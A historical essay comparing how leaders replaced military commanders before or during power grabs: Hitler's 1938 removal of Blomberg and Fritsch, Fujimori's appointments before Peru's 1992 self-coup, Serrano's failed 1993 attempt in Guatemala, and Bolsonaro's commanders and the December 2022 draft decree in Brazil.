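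The most likely explanation is that Hitler took advantage of Blomberg's removal, which he had not planned, to remove Fritsch as well. He had distrusted his generals for years, and the scandal over Blomberg weakened them all at once. Fritsch had also become easier to replace, because the second rearmament programme was due to end in March. If so, this was an enabling purge without a long-prepared plan, and even someone who knew about the November meeting would have found it hard to predict.

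### What the newspapers printed

Foreign journalists noticed the crisis before the announcement. On 31 January the Daily Telegraph's Berlin correspondent reported that Blomberg's marriage had caused a storm of criticism in the army. *Unrest in Army* (1938), the version of his report printed in New Zealand's Manawatu Standard, also says that many officers disliked the regime's foreign policy and its treatment of the churches, and that leading Nazis were considering whether Blomberg could stay. Three days later, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Problems for Nazis* (1938), The Times confirmed that Blomberg had resigned, but said that well-informed people in Berlin doubted there was a serious crisis.

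Germans learned much less. The government had told newspapers to print news of the wedding without comment or headlines, and later forbade them to report on the honeymoon. The New Zealand Herald's *Disciplinary Measure* (1938) carried a Telegraph report that the secret police had confiscated twenty foreign newspapers while the German press printed nothing about the crisis. When the changes became official, the propaganda ministry suggested a headline saying that both men had left at their own request for health reasons. Fritsch had unintentionally supplied this pretext in his letter asking Hitler for leave, in which he proposed to report himself sick for the sake of appearances.

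Foreign newspapers quickly saw that Hitler had gained power over the army. The Times correspondent wrote that the removals were apparently the biggest purge of the German armed forces in modern times. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch ran the headline *Hitler Ousts Army Chiefs, Gives Nazi Party Control, Takes Command Himself*. But the Times correspondent also saw signs of a compromise, in which the generals had got rid of Blomberg and had to give up Fritsch in return. This was a reasonable mistake, since many generals did want Blomberg gone.

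The Spectator came closest to understanding what the removals meant. It thought the real question was whether the generals could still influence Hitler by threatening to resign together, and it concluded that they could not and that "the most effective restraint" on the party's policies was gone. It also saw that the secret police had shown their power over the highest men in the state. But it hoped that Hitler might use his political gifts to reach a peaceful settlement abroad.

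Outsiders lacked evidence of how Hitler meant to use his new power. Foreign correspondents could see who had gone, but they had not read Hossbach's record of the November meeting, which became public only at the Nuremberg trials. With it, they would have known that Austria was one of Hitler's first targets and that Fritsch and Blomberg had argued against taking the risk so soon. German troops entered Austria 36 days after the announcement, and Hitler began the Second World War by attacking Poland almost nineteen months after it.

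### Who could still refuse

Fritsch obtained a trial before a special military court, and Göring presided. The court's investigators found Captain von Frisch, and the president of the Reich military court asked Hitler to drop the case, but Hitler let the trial go ahead. Göring got Schmidt to withdraw his accusation, but he prevented the court from examining the Gestapo's part in the affair and refused to question Himmler or Heydrich.

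The judges acquitted Fritsch on 18 March, six days after German troops had marched into Austria to cheering crowds. According to Merglen, German newspapers reported on 1 April that Hitler had congratulated Fritsch on his recovery, which kept up the story about his health. Fritsch never got his command back. In August Hitler made him honorary colonel of his old artillery regiment, and he died with it outside Warsaw in September 1939.

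The acquittal shows that military judges could still reach a verdict Hitler did not want. It had little practical effect, because Brauchitsch was already running the army and Hitler had just won a great success. Fritsch considered challenging Himmler to a duel and drafted a letter to him, but never sent it.

Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army's general staff, had defended Fritsch throughout the crisis and kept his own post. In the summer of 1938 he wrote a series of memoranda warning that an attack on Czechoslovakia would lead to a war with Britain and France that Germany would lose. He wanted the leading generals to threaten to resign together, a power The Spectator thought they had lost in February. Brauchitsch let them hear Beck's arguments in August but would not lead a joint refusal. Beck resigned alone on 18 August, and Hitler asked him to keep his resignation secret while the crisis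 over Czechoslovakia lasted.

Beck's successor, Franz Halder, also feared a war with the western powers and joined a plot to arrest Hitler as soon as Hitler ordered the attack. General Erwin von Witzleben, who commanded the Berlin military district, was to provide the troops. Hans Oster, an officer in military intelligence, kept the conspirators in touch. Helldorf, whose file had ended Blomberg's career, was ready to keep the Berlin police from interfering.

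The plotters needed Britain and France to stand firm, because they expected soldiers to turn against Hitler only if he was about to start a disastrous war. At Munich on 30 September, the two countries agreed to let Germany take the Czech border regions, and the plotters gave up. Whether they would have acted is uncertain. Much of what historians know about the plot comes from participants who described it after the war, when they had good reason to stress their resistance.

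Even so, the purge had left potential refusers in important posts. Halder had access to the army's plans, and Witzleben had troops near the government quarter. Neither Blomberg nor Fritsch had ever tried to use troops against Hitler. But the purge had also put Brauchitsch at the head of the army, and other generals looked to the holder of that post for a lead. He owed Hitler his promotion, and Hitler had allowed him to divorce and remarry. Many accounts add that Hitler gave him money to settle the divorce, though Janßen and Tobias found no proof of it.

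The public learned of Beck's departure only at the end of October, a month after the danger of war had passed. *Army Purge* (1938), a cable from Berlin printed in the Timaru Herald, counted him as the seventeenth high army official to leave within a year. It still attributed the February retirements to a row over Blomberg's marriage to a typist.

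## Peru, 1990–1992: new commanders before Fujimori's self-coup

When Alberto Fujimori changed his commanders, he was in a much weaker position than Hitler had been. He was a former university rector who had never held political office before he won Peru's presidential run-off on 10 June 1990. His party, Cambio 90, was a few months old. As Palmer (1992) notes in *Perú 1992*, he was the first of the three presidents elected since 1980 whose party had a minority in both chambers of Congress. He also inherited a collapsing economy, in which prices rose by 7,650% in 1990.

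The Shining Path (Sendero Luminoso), a Maoist guerrilla movement, had been fighting the Peruvian state since 1980. Peru's truth commission, the Comisión de la Verdad y Reconciliación, estimates in its *Informe Final* that 69,280 people died in the conflict between 1980 and 2000. Fujimori had no definite plan for the war and no experienced party to staff his ministries. In *State Reform, Coalitions, And The Neoliberal Autogolpe In Peru*, Mauceri calls the military the cornerstone of the coalition Fujimori built after the election, which also included technocrats, foreign lenders and business.

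Most of the evidence about who chose the commanders comes from Fujimori's trial. In April 2009, Peru's supreme court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for his part in killings and kidnappings (Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República, *Decisión*). Other chapters of the judgment trace the appointments officer by officer. Many of the witnesses had served the regime and had an interest in blaming as much as possible on Vladimiro Montesinos.

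### An adviser without a post

Montesinos was a former army captain. The army discharged him in 1976 after accusations that he sold military secrets, according to *Peru's Fujimori*, a Christian Science Monitor article published a few weeks after the self-coup. He then became a lawyer, and his clients included several known drug traffickers. From 1989 he also passed information to the National Intelligence Service (SIN).

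Montesinos met Fujimori during the 1990 campaign, when a member of Congress accused the candidate of tax fraud. Francisco Loayza, a sociologist who worked for both the campaign and the national intelligence service (SIN), recommended Montesinos as a lawyer. By Loayza's account, Montesinos needed only three days to get a prosecutor's ruling that delayed the case for at least three months.

After the run-off, Fujimori moved into the Círculo Militar, an army officers' club in Lima, saying he needed to be safe. His running mate, Máximo San Román, testified that guards at the club at first tried to keep even him out. He also said that Fujimori's circle planned the first military and police changes there. *La intervención de Alberto Fujimori Fujimori*, the chapter of the Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República's judgment that covers Fujimori's role, dates Montesinos's search for reliable men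 to 10 June, the day of the run-off.

Fujimori wanted to put Montesinos in charge of the SIN, but the prime minister, Juan Carlos Hurtado Miller, objected. Montesinos instead became an adviser to its leadership, at first without a written appointment. This made him harder to hold to account, because there was no official decision for Congress or the press to examine.

### The changes of July and August 1990

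Fujimori took office on 28 July 1990 and immediately replaced the heads of the navy and the air force. He kept the army's commander, General Jorge Zegarra, until the end of the year. *Cuestiones de Hecho*, the findings of fact in the Peruvian Supreme Court's judgment, links the two replacements to tensions over the new list of commanders, which the head of the SIN had discussed with Fujimori before the inauguration.

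Admiral Panizo, the navy's chief, was one of the commanders Mauceri describes as hostile. At that time the heads of the three services shared control of the Joint Command, which directed combined operations, and its president could give orders only on behalf of all three. A navy or air force chief who objected to an order could therefore have delayed it, even without many troops in Lima.

Colonel Córdova, the head of the army's intelligence service, also lost his post on 28 July. The journalist Gustavo Gorriti, who had been investigating Montesinos since 1983, testified that Córdova had to leave because he had circulated Montesinos's record. A note from Córdova's service, dated 13 July, sets out that record, and San Román said he handed it to Fujimori. The Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República's chapter on the SIN, *El Servicio de Inteligencia Nacional*, treats the note as support for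 Gorriti's account. If Gorriti was right, the removal protected Montesinos, Fujimori's adviser, and may have had nothing to do with Congress.

Fujimori also chose two active-duty army generals as ministers, Jorge Torres Aciego for defence and General Alvarado for the interior. He admitted at his trial that Montesinos had recommended both. Putting an active general in charge of the Interior Ministry was unusual, and it gave the army control of the police. Within weeks Fujimori had purged the police command of men appointed by his predecessor, Alan García. Montesinos also recommended the new police chief, General Adolfo Cuba y Escobedo.

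Much of this had an ordinary explanation. García had filled the state with supporters of his party, APRA, and a new president would naturally want to replace them. Mauceri's later article, *Return of the caudillo* (1997), describes a "veritable purge" of political appointees throughout the bureaucracy as well. Fujimori may also have feared a coup, since he had no party that could bring people into the streets to defend him. However, a discharged captain with no official post was helping to choose the generals, which was the strangest thing about the changes in August 1990.

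### How an officer got his post

In November 1990 Colonel Pinto Cárdenas took a colleague, Colonel Silva Mendoza, to Montesinos's house and introduced the two men. Montesinos told Silva that he would propose him as head of the army's intelligence service, and the appointment was settled within about ten days. A year later Montesinos telephoned Silva to tell him about his next post. Pinto succeeded Silva at the intelligence service.

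General Julio Salazar Monroe met Montesinos at the Círculo Militar in the weeks before Fujimori's inauguration. Montesinos invited him home and offered to put him forward as head of the SIN. Salazar took over on 14 January 1991, replacing General Edwin Díaz, who had let Montesinos into the service. Several witnesses said that Salazar was head in name only and that Montesinos ran the SIN.

Many of these changes came around the turn of the year, when commanders retired and others moved up. General Villanueva Valdivia took over the army for 1991, with General Nicolás Hermoza Ríos as his chief of staff. General José Valdivia Dueñas took command of the Second Military Region, which included Lima. Human Rights Watch's *Peru* reports that he was implicated in a massacre of at least 28 people at Cayara in 1988, and that he became chief of staff of the Joint Command in January 1992. He had a reason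 to support a government that would not prosecute him, much as Funk did in Germany.

Montesinos also controlled what reached the president. Hermoza told a congressional inquiry that Fujimori had introduced Montesinos as his representative at the Defence Ministry, and that all the ministry's resolutions therefore went to the SIN first. According to a former SIN adviser, senior officers could reach Fujimori only through Montesinos. An officer who wanted a promotion therefore had to please Montesinos, whatever his own commander thought of him. General Rodolfo Robles called this a "parallel loyalty".

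The pressure became cruder later in the regime. *Acusación Constitucional Nº190*, a formal accusation against Fujimori, includes a statement by the former navy chief Antonio Ibárcena that Fujimori ordered newly promoted admirals to sign undated requests for retirement. A president who holds such a letter can dismiss an admiral at any time and present the departure as voluntary.

### The decrees of November 1991

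In June 1991 Congress gave Fujimori 150 days to legislate by decree on the war, employment and investment. He issued more than 120 decrees in November, shortly before the time ran out. Two of them, both dated 12 November, changed who could command the armed forces and for how long. The Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República's *Las Fuerzas Armadas y el gobierno de Alberto Fujimori Fujimori* explains their effect:

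- Until then, the presidency of the Joint Command had passed each year from one service chief to the next. Under Decree 743, Fujimori could give it to whichever of the three he preferred, for as long as he liked. The holder now commanded alone instead of sharing control with the other two.
- Officers normally had to retire at a fixed age or after 35 years of service. Under Decree 752, the chiefs of the three services were exempt while they held their posts.

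Fujimori said at his trial that he had needed continuity in the war, and that a commander chosen by seniority for a single year could not work effectively. This was more than a pretext. Mauceri, a critic of Fujimori, also found that yearly rotation had damaged the campaign against the Shining Path, because regional commanders left before they had learned much and their successors often changed the strategy.

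But the decrees also made the top commanders more dependent on the president. He could now keep a general who pleased him long past the normal retirement age. Rivals below that general could no longer simply wait their turn, because they might have to retire before the post became free.

Hermoza was the first to benefit. Fujimori made him commander of the army on 20 December 1991 and president of the Joint Command on 1 January 1992. Hermoza also headed a new operational command for the war inside Peru. The army had had three commanders in Fujimori's first year and a half as president, but Hermoza held the Joint Command until August 1998.

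Congress repealed six of the November decrees, including one that had put all military and police intelligence under the SIN, but it did not repeal 743 or 752. It objected to the powers that most obviously threatened civil liberties and left Fujimori's new freedom to choose commanders in place.

| Date | Change | Lead time before 5 April 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 1990 | New navy and air force chiefs; head of army intelligence removed | 20 months |
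| 14 January 1991 | Salazar Monroe becomes head of the SIN | Nearly 15 months |
| 12 November 1991 | Decrees 743 and 752 | Nearly 5 months |
| 20 December 1991 | Hermoza Ríos becomes commander of the army | 3½ months |
| 1 January 1992 | Hermoza Ríos becomes president of the Joint Command | Just over 3 months |

### What Peruvians could see coming

The press noticed the changes from the beginning. On 13 August 1990, just over two weeks after the inauguration, the news magazine *Caretas* called Montesinos a new Rasputin and said he was playing a key part in the police purge. It also reported that the head of army intelligence, a critic of Montesinos, had been forced to retire.

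By mid-1991, according to Mauceri, many Peruvians were asking what the military meant to do with its new powers. The purges fed rumours that Fujimori was planning an "autogolpe", which the government vehemently denied. People therefore correctly suspected a self-coup months before it happened, partly because of the purges.

Yet Palmer, writing five weeks later, called the coup a surprise to Peruvians as well as foreigners. Bernard Aronson, the senior American diplomat for Latin America, was in Peru that day and was due to meet Fujimori the next morning. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that outsiders could have anticipated the coup, and noted that some Peruvian journalists had warned that it might be imminent.

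Part of the difficulty was that the rumours included no date. The personnel changes had been going on for 20 months, so by April 1992 another loyal appointment was unremarkable. Fujimori was also getting much of what he wanted by legal means. Congress had passed nearly all his programme in the first two years, and polls at the end of 1991 put his support at 60% to 70%.

The US embassy had good sources but also misjudged the situation. On 23 August 1990 it reported to Washington that Montesinos seemed to be losing the president's support because of attacks in the press, when in fact he was about to become more powerful. The cable was secret at the time, as were the note on his record and his conversations with officers at home. The public knew who had been appointed, and often that Montesinos was behind the appointments, but not what he had asked for in return.

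The best late warning was Fujimori's quarrel with Congress. His supporters lost the presidency of both chambers, and Congress repealed the security decrees. Early in 1992 he stepped up his attacks on the legislators, whom much of the public already considered corrupt. A president who quarrels with Congress just after appointing his own army chief is more worrying than one who has only made the appointment. But presidents often quarrel with hostile congresses, and most of these quarrels do not end in a coup.

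### 5 April 1992

The planners met in February or March to decide how far the coup should go. On 3 April the heads of the armed forces, the police and the SIN gathered at Hermoza's official residence. Fujimori told them he needed to take extreme but temporary measures to pacify the country. The next day, at army headquarters, Hermoza, Montesinos and the army's senior commanders assigned each unit its area. The SIN drafted the president's speech.

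On the evening of Sunday 5 April 1992, Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, suspending the constitution and reorganizing the courts. Troops and police took control of Lima and the main provincial cities and occupied the Congress building, the Palace of Justice and the offices of newspapers and broadcasters. They detained 21 journalists and put the leaders of both chambers under house arrest.

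In its 2009 verdict, the Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República ordered prosecutors to charge Montesinos, Hermoza and Colonel Pinto with kidnapping Gorriti, one of the journalists, and to charge Hermoza with rebellion as well. Pinto had become head of army intelligence only a few months before the coup.

No commander is known to have refused orders that day. The armed forces declared their support in a statement on 6 April. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994) notes that the military had its own interest in closing Congress, because the opposition majority had been blocking decrees that would have given the military more power.

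Civilians did resist. Felipe Osterling, the president of the Senate, called for civil disobedience, and soldiers closed a radio station, Antena 1, that broadcast the call. Members of the dissolved Congress kept meeting semi-secretly and swore in San Román, the first vice-president, as constitutional president. He had no troops, and few people followed him. Polls in the three weeks after the coup showed between 70% and 83% support for Fujimori.

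This makes it hard to tell how much the purge mattered. An officer who refused on 5 April would have been defending an unpopular Congress against a popular president in the middle of a war. Many officers might have obeyed even if Fujimori had not replaced any commanders. But the appointments clearly gave him a small group he could trust to plan the operation without leaking it or arguing about it.

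### Judges, officials and the plot of November 1992

Fujimori's purge of the courts came after the self-coup. His government dismissed thirteen members of the Supreme Court, the chief public prosecutor and more than a hundred other judges and prosecutors, and passed laws that stopped them from appealing. The government said they were corrupt. Human Rights Watch concluded that it had chosen whom to dismiss arbitrarily or for political reasons, since it replaced them with its own supporters.

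Some of the dismissed judges had tried to use the law against the new regime. One had accepted a petition for the release of three jailed police generals, and two had accepted one from colleagues protesting their dismissal. After the purge, three of the new Supreme Court judges upheld a defamation charge against Enrique Zileri, the publisher of *Caretas*, because his magazine had called one of Fujimori's advisers a Rasputin. He was fined $40,000.

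Fujimori's removal of judges hints at his motives, since fear of a coup can hardly explain it, but it came too late to be a warning. Before April 1992 he could insult the judges but could not legally dismiss them all. Once soldiers were in their building, he no longer needed to win them over.

Officers made one serious attempt to reverse the self-coup. A group of retired and serving officers, led by the retired General Jaime Salinas Sedó, planned to remove Fujimori and restore the 1979 constitution. The government discovered the plot on 13 November, nine days before elections for a new assembly, and arrested Salinas Sedó.

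Mauceri sees the plot as a sign of wider unrest in the armed forces. Some officers disliked the high command's closeness to Fujimori and thought his reforms threatened the military as an institution. The government watched officers for signs of disloyalty and improved living conditions for senior commanders. It had gained prestige in September, when the police captured the Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán.

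Salinas Sedó's case shows that a purge can make resistance harder to organize even if it doesn't end it. Seven months after the coup, some officers were still willing to risk prison for the constitution. But a retired general has no troops of his own, so he must persuade serving officers to join him, and each conversation gives the intelligence service another chance to discover the plan.

### Plan Verde and the question of who was using whom

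Some of the officers may have planned an authoritarian government before Fujimori was elected and needed only a civilian to lead it, whereas this account has so far treated the officers as people he had to bring under control.

The evidence for this is Plan Verde (Green Plan), a set of documents that the magazine *Oiga* published in 1993. They seem to date from 1989 and 1990 and describe how a group of officers would take power and run Peru for many years, with a market economy and tight political control. The truth commission, in a passage that Peru's Supreme Court cites, says Montesinos introduced Fujimori to the armed forces' secret plans during Fujimori's weeks at the Círculo Militar. If these included Plan Verde, Fujimori knew of it before he took office.

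Events fit this theory quite well. The army kept its commander in July 1990 while the navy and air force lost theirs, as expected if Fujimori's partners were mainly in the army. The SIN had helped his campaign. The 1991 decrees gave the armed forces powers they had long wanted, and Fujimori restored those decrees after closing Congress. The Christian Science Monitor was unsure in 1992 whether he was the coup's commander or its puppet.

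But a plan written by some officers does not show that the forces were united behind it, and they were already divided over how to fight the Shining Path. If the whole institution had supported Fujimori and Montesinos, they would hardly have needed to retire hostile commanders, route every decision through the SIN and spy on officers. Their partners did not keep the upper hand either. Díaz, whose service had helped Fujimori win, lost it within six months of the inauguration. The Monitor expected the military to discard Fujimori soon, but he stayed in office until 2000, two years after Hermoza's command ended. By then, according to Toche Medrano's *Guerra y democracia* (2008), the SIN's political influence had disrupted the forces' organization and corruption had spread among their commanders.

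Fujimori's dealings with the military seem best described as a partnership with one faction and a purge of the others. The distinction matters to an outside observer because a president does not have to replace commanders who are already willing partners. If Fujimori had found every service as friendly as the army, he might have kept all three commanders in July 1990, and the clearest early sign would have been missing.

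### Guatemala, 1993: the same move without the army

On 25 May 1993, President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala attempted a self-coup like Fujimori's. He dissolved Congress, dismissed the highest courts and suspended parts of the constitution. Like Fujimori, he had no majority in Congress and accused it of corruption. He was out of office a week later. The political scientist Maxwell Cameron and others have compared the two cases because similar actions had opposite results.

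The army went along with Serrano at first. But the judges of the Constitutional Court met despite their dismissal and declared his decree void, and the electoral tribunal refused to organize the vote he wanted. The United States suspended aid and threatened Guatemala's trade privileges, which turned business leaders against him. On 1 June the military leadership withdrew its support and Serrano had to leave office. Congress then chose the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, to replace him.

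The comparison with Peru does not prove that Serrano failed because he had not purged his generals. The defence minister who abandoned him, General José Domingo García Samayoa, was his own appointee. Serrano also lacked the public support that made it easy for Peru's officers to obey. Guatemala's army was powerful and used to acting politically, and Grewal finds that such armies are more willing to refuse a president.

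The timing of refusals probably mattered as well. In Peru the commanders had agreed on their tasks before anybody else knew of the plan, and the judges who later tried to apply the law faced a government that was already secure. In Guatemala the court ruled while the officers were still undecided, which let them abandon Serrano and say they were enforcing the constitution.

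## Brazil, 2021–2022: replaced commanders who still refused

In December 2022, two of Brazil's three service chiefs refused to support a self-coup before one began, although President Jair Bolsonaro had appointed both of them. He had replaced the whole military leadership less than two years earlier. Guatemala's defence minister also deserted the president who had appointed him, but only about a week after the self-coup there began.

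Bolsonaro, a retired army captain, took office in January 2019 and filled much of his government with military men. On 29 March 2021 he removed his defence minister, the retired general Fernando Azevedo e Silva. The commanders of the army, navy and air force left the next day.

### The departures of March 2021

The Defence Ministry gave no reason, and accounts differed on whether the three commanders had resigned or been dismissed. Devanny and de Carvalho (2021), in *Politics and Civil-Military Relations*, wrote that they resigned in protest at Azevedo's removal. BloombergQuint's *Bolsonaro Fires 3 Military Chiefs After Sacking Defense Head* reported that they were dismissed. Both may be partly right, since according to AS/COA, an Americas policy organization, the commanders had their resignation letters ready but the new defence minister, General Walter Braga Netto, dismissed them first.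 It was the first time all three service chiefs had left together since Brazil returned to democracy 36 years earlier.

Most of the reported reasons concerned the pandemic. Bolsonaro attacked state governors' lockdowns, which the three commanders had said they would not interfere with. General Edson Pujol, the head of the army, also disagreed with the president's handling of the disease. A columnist quoted by Channels TV (2021) wrote that Azevedo was "uncomfortable with Bolsonaro's use of the military for political ends". Crisis Group, a conflict research group, thought Bolsonaro had fired Azevedo because he could not count on Azevedo's unquestioning loyalty.

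These men might therefore have refused an order, but the order they seemed likely to refuse was to use troops against governors. The next presidential election was 18 months away. The replacements also had an ordinary political explanation, since BloombergQuint reported that Bolsonaro's allies in Congress had pushed for a wider cabinet reshuffle.

Some commentators worried that Bolsonaro was trying to bring the forces under his personal control, while others noticed that the army was moving away from him. Leonardo Barreto, an analyst quoted by Rappler, said that the army had been "extremely traumatized" by the record of Eduardo Pazuello, a serving general who had been health minister, and wanted to withdraw from prominent roles in the government. Crisis Group suggested that senior officers might prefer protecting themselves from the effects of Bolsonaro's rule to defending him unconditionally,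 which proved largely correct.

Bolsonaro announced the new commanders on 31 March. AS/COA notes that Braga Netto departed from tradition in choosing the heads of the army and navy. A year later Braga Netto left the ministry to run for vice-president, and the army's commander, General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, succeeded him. General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes took over the army.

| Post | Left in March 2021 | Appointed then | In post in December 2022 | Response to the draft decree |
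|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | Azevedo e Silva | Braga Netto | Nogueira | Pressed the commanders to agree, according to police |
| Army | Pujol | Nogueira | Freire Gomes | Refused |
| Navy | Ilques Barbosa | Almir Garnier | Garnier | Agreed, according to the other two chiefs |
| Air force | Antonio Carlos Bermudez | Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior | Baptista Júnior | Refused |

The two men chosen against tradition in 2021, Nogueira and Garnier, were later among those convicted over the plot, while Baptista Júnior refused to join it. This fits the idea that unusual promotions are a warning sign, though three appointments are too few to prove it.

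### What Brazilians could see before the election

Prosecutors say the conspiracy began in mid-2021, a few months after the dismissals. If they are right, Bolsonaro probably did not replace his commanders to carry out a plan he already had.

Bolsonaro's speeches were a much clearer warning than his appointments. The Procuradoria-Geral da República, the federal prosecution office, reviewed them at his trial. In July 2021 he told viewers of a live broadcast that the armed forces were ready to act at any time. On 7 September, Brazil's independence day, he told a crowd in São Paulo that he would leave office only in prison, dead or victorious. In July 2022 he invited foreign ambassadors to his residence and told them that the electronic voting system was unreliable.

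Other preparations were secret. At a cabinet meeting on 5 July 2022, with the service chiefs present, Bolsonaro demanded that ministers repeat his claims about the voting machines. Police later found a recording of the meeting. Prosecutors say that the heads of the highway police used a map of districts that had voted heavily for his opponent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, to plan roadblocks that would delay voters. Such roadblocks would not help a president guard against a military coup.

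### The draft decree and the three commanders

Lula won the run-off on 30 October 2022 and was due to take office on 1 January. Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside army bases and called for the military to intervene.

According to the police report, as summarized by Correio Braziliense (2024), Bolsonaro and his aides worked on a decree to stop the transfer of power. It would have used an emergency power in the constitution to declare a "state of defence" over the Superior Electoral Court, and created a commission to review whether the election had been legal. An early version also ordered the arrest of two Supreme Court judges and the president of the Senate. Police say Bolsonaro cut the list to Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who headed the electoral court. On 7 December, just over 20 months after the dismissals, he presented the text to the commanders.

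What happened in the meetings rests mainly on the testimony of Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior. Freire Gomes gave the most careful account in June 2025, when the court brought him face to face with Anderson Torres, Bolsonaro's former justice minister. The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Termo de Assentada* (2025), the Supreme Court's record of that hearing, sets out what he said:

- On 7 December an aide read out parts of a document that pointed towards emergency powers or the use of troops to keep order. Bolsonaro called it a study and did not ask the commanders for their opinion. Baptista Júnior was absent.
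- Over the following week there were more meetings, at which the measures became more concrete.
- Freire Gomes told Bolsonaro that nobody had found signs of fraud, and that he could face legal action and even arrest if he signed such a decree. He urged him to think about "the day after", because one exceptional measure would lead to others.
- Bolsonaro agreed with him and did not raise the matter again.

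On 14 December Nogueira called the commanders to the Defence Ministry. According to Brazil Reports, Freire Gomes told police that he saw a new version of the decree there and that he and Baptista Júnior strongly opposed it. In the 2025 hearing, however, he said the meeting had ended before anyone read out a document.

The two chiefs also differ about how far Freire Gomes went. Baptista Júnior testified that Freire Gomes told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes says he only explained the legal consequences. In May 2025, Moraes, who was presiding over the case and was also one of the plot's intended victims, warned Freire Gomes in court that a witness could not claim to have forgotten what he had told the police (Correio Braziliense, 2025). Freire Gomes refused in both versions, but a threat of arrest from the head of the army would have been much harder for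 Bolsonaro to ignore.

Both men said Garnier supported the president. Freire Gomes said the admiral put himself "at the disposal" of Bolsonaro, according to Jornal do Tocantins, and Baptista Júnior said Garnier offered troops. The two witnesses had some interest in stressing their resistance, since neither had told the public about the meetings at the time. But they agree on the main points, and police found draft decrees, messages and written plans that support their accounts.

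The plotters then tried to change the chiefs' minds. Freire Gomes received a message that the navy was "cohesive", according to IHU (2025). Online campaigns called both chiefs traitors and communists. When a former officer proposed throwing Freire Gomes to the lions, Braga Netto replied, "offer his head", according to messages from the police report quoted by IHU (2024).

General Mário Fernandes admitted writing a separate plan to kill Lula, his running mate and Moraes, but called it an exercise in imagination. Prosecutors say that men and weapons were already in Brasília, and that the operation stopped because Bolsonaro never signed the decree. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, a crowd stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Prosecutors consider this the plotters' last hope of drawing in the army.

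### The judgment and the defence

On 11 September 2025, a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and seven others by four votes to one. Bolsonaro received 27 years and three months in prison. Labour Solidarity, a left-wing website, lists sentences of 26 years for Braga Netto, 24 each for Garnier and Torres, and 19 for Nogueira. Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior appeared only as witnesses.

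The court had to decide whether there had been a coup attempt. The prosecutors argued that a president who calls in his commanders and shows them a decree has already begun the coup, whether or not he signs it. Justice Luiz Fux disagreed and voted to acquit Bolsonaro on all five counts. MercoPress (2025) reports that he also voted to acquit Nogueira and Garnier, reasoning that Garnier's attendance at meetings was not enough to convict him. The Cline Center's coup dataset reflects a narrower view of an attempt than the prosecutors', and classes the events of December 2022 as a conspiracy.

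Bolsonaro denies the charges. In *Embargos de Declaração* (2025), an appeal filed that October, his lawyers complained that they had received 70 terabytes of badly organized evidence while witnesses were already testifying. They also challenged his conviction for the events of 8 January. The judges had treated the rioters as his instruments, but the legal commentary they cited applied that concept to people who act without guilt, and the court had already found many of the rioters guilty. This is a serious objection to part of the judgment, but it does not concern the meetings of December 2022.

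Torres denied giving legal advice on emergency powers. He said the draft found at his home was a badly written paper, freely available online, that he had meant to throw away. Freire Gomes partly supported him, testifying that Torres was not at the meetings of 7 and 14 December and had never encouraged anything illegal in his presence. Nogueira's lawyer said his client had tried to talk Bolsonaro out of it. When Justice Cármen Lúcia asked "Out of what?", the lawyer answered "Any exceptional measure" (Correio Braziliense, 2025). This implied that Bolsonaro had been considering one.

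Bolsonaro is serving his sentence at home because of poor health. In October 2026 his lawyers asked the court to overturn the conviction, and prosecutors opposed the request in November (Ribeiro, *Bolsonaro's last setback leaves Brazil's far right without a referee*, 2026). On 6 December a majority of the Supreme Court voted to uphold a law that could shorten his sentence, though it is not yet clear by how much (The Straits Times, *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law*, 2026).

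### Why his own appointees refused

Bolsonaro had appointed every man in the table, including the four who left in 2021. Appointment gave these officers a reason to be grateful, but it did not make them dependent in the way that Montesinos's files and favours made officers dependent in Peru. Freire Gomes was already at the top of his profession, and Bolsonaro, with less than four weeks left in office, had little more to offer him and little time to punish him.

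The army also had an interest in staying out. It had already lost prestige through Pazuello, and it would have had to supply most of the troops and take most of the blame. The navy is smaller and would have had less to do, which may have made it easier for Garnier to agree. But the two men may equally have chosen differently because of their opinions of Bolsonaro, and the testimony doesn't establish which explanation is right.

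Freire Gomes said he refused on legal grounds. The armed forces had examined the voting system and found no fraud, though Nogueira then issued a statement saying their work could neither confirm nor rule it out. This gave the commanders good reason to think the decree's pretext was false. An officer who obeyed it could not easily claim later that he thought he was defending a fair election.

Doubt about whether the others would go along probably mattered too. The message about the navy was probably meant to persuade Freire Gomes that he would not be acting alone. Witnesses said that Bolsonaro would sign once he had the forces' support, so each chief could stop the plan without disobeying a signed order. But neither of the two who refused is known to have cited such doubt as his reason, and Freire Gomes had already warned the president before the meeting of 14 December.

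The effect of foreign pressure is harder to assess. In July 2022 Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, told a conference in Brasília that armed forces should be under firm civilian control. In September the US Senate urged the US government to reconsider its relations with any Brazilian government that took power undemocratically. Senior officers knew that they could lose American cooperation if there was a coup. Freire Gomes did not mention this in the 2025 hearing, but a general would be unlikely to tell a Brazilian court that he had acted on American advice. The pressure also applied to all three services, so it cannot by itself explain why the navy's chief gave a different answer.

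Bolsonaro could still have dismissed Freire Gomes in December 2022. He may have feared that removing the head of the army during a disputed transfer of power would reveal the plan, or that the next general would also refuse. The 2021 purge had caused him less trouble partly because no such plan was visible yet.

### Lula's dismissal of the army commander

Freire Gomes left his post on 30 December 2022, and General Júlio César de Arruda, chosen by Lula's team, replaced him. On the night of 8 January the army kept police from clearing the protest camp outside its headquarters until the next morning. Lula dismissed Arruda on 21 January. Lula's defence minister, José Múcio, said the riots had damaged trust in the army's command. Newspapers also reported that Arruda had refused to cancel the appointment of Bolsonaro's former aide Mauro Cid to command a battalion near the capital.

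Lula's dismissal of Arruda looked much like what Bolsonaro did in 2021, when he too removed a head of the army he did not trust. But Lula had just faced an attack on his government, and he gave his reason in public. Arruda's successor, General Tomás Ribeiro Paiva, had told his troops a few days earlier to respect the election result whoever won. That public commitment would also have bound him if Lula had later lost an election. Lula did not go on to seize power, and in October 2026 he won re-election against Bolsonaro's son Flávio.

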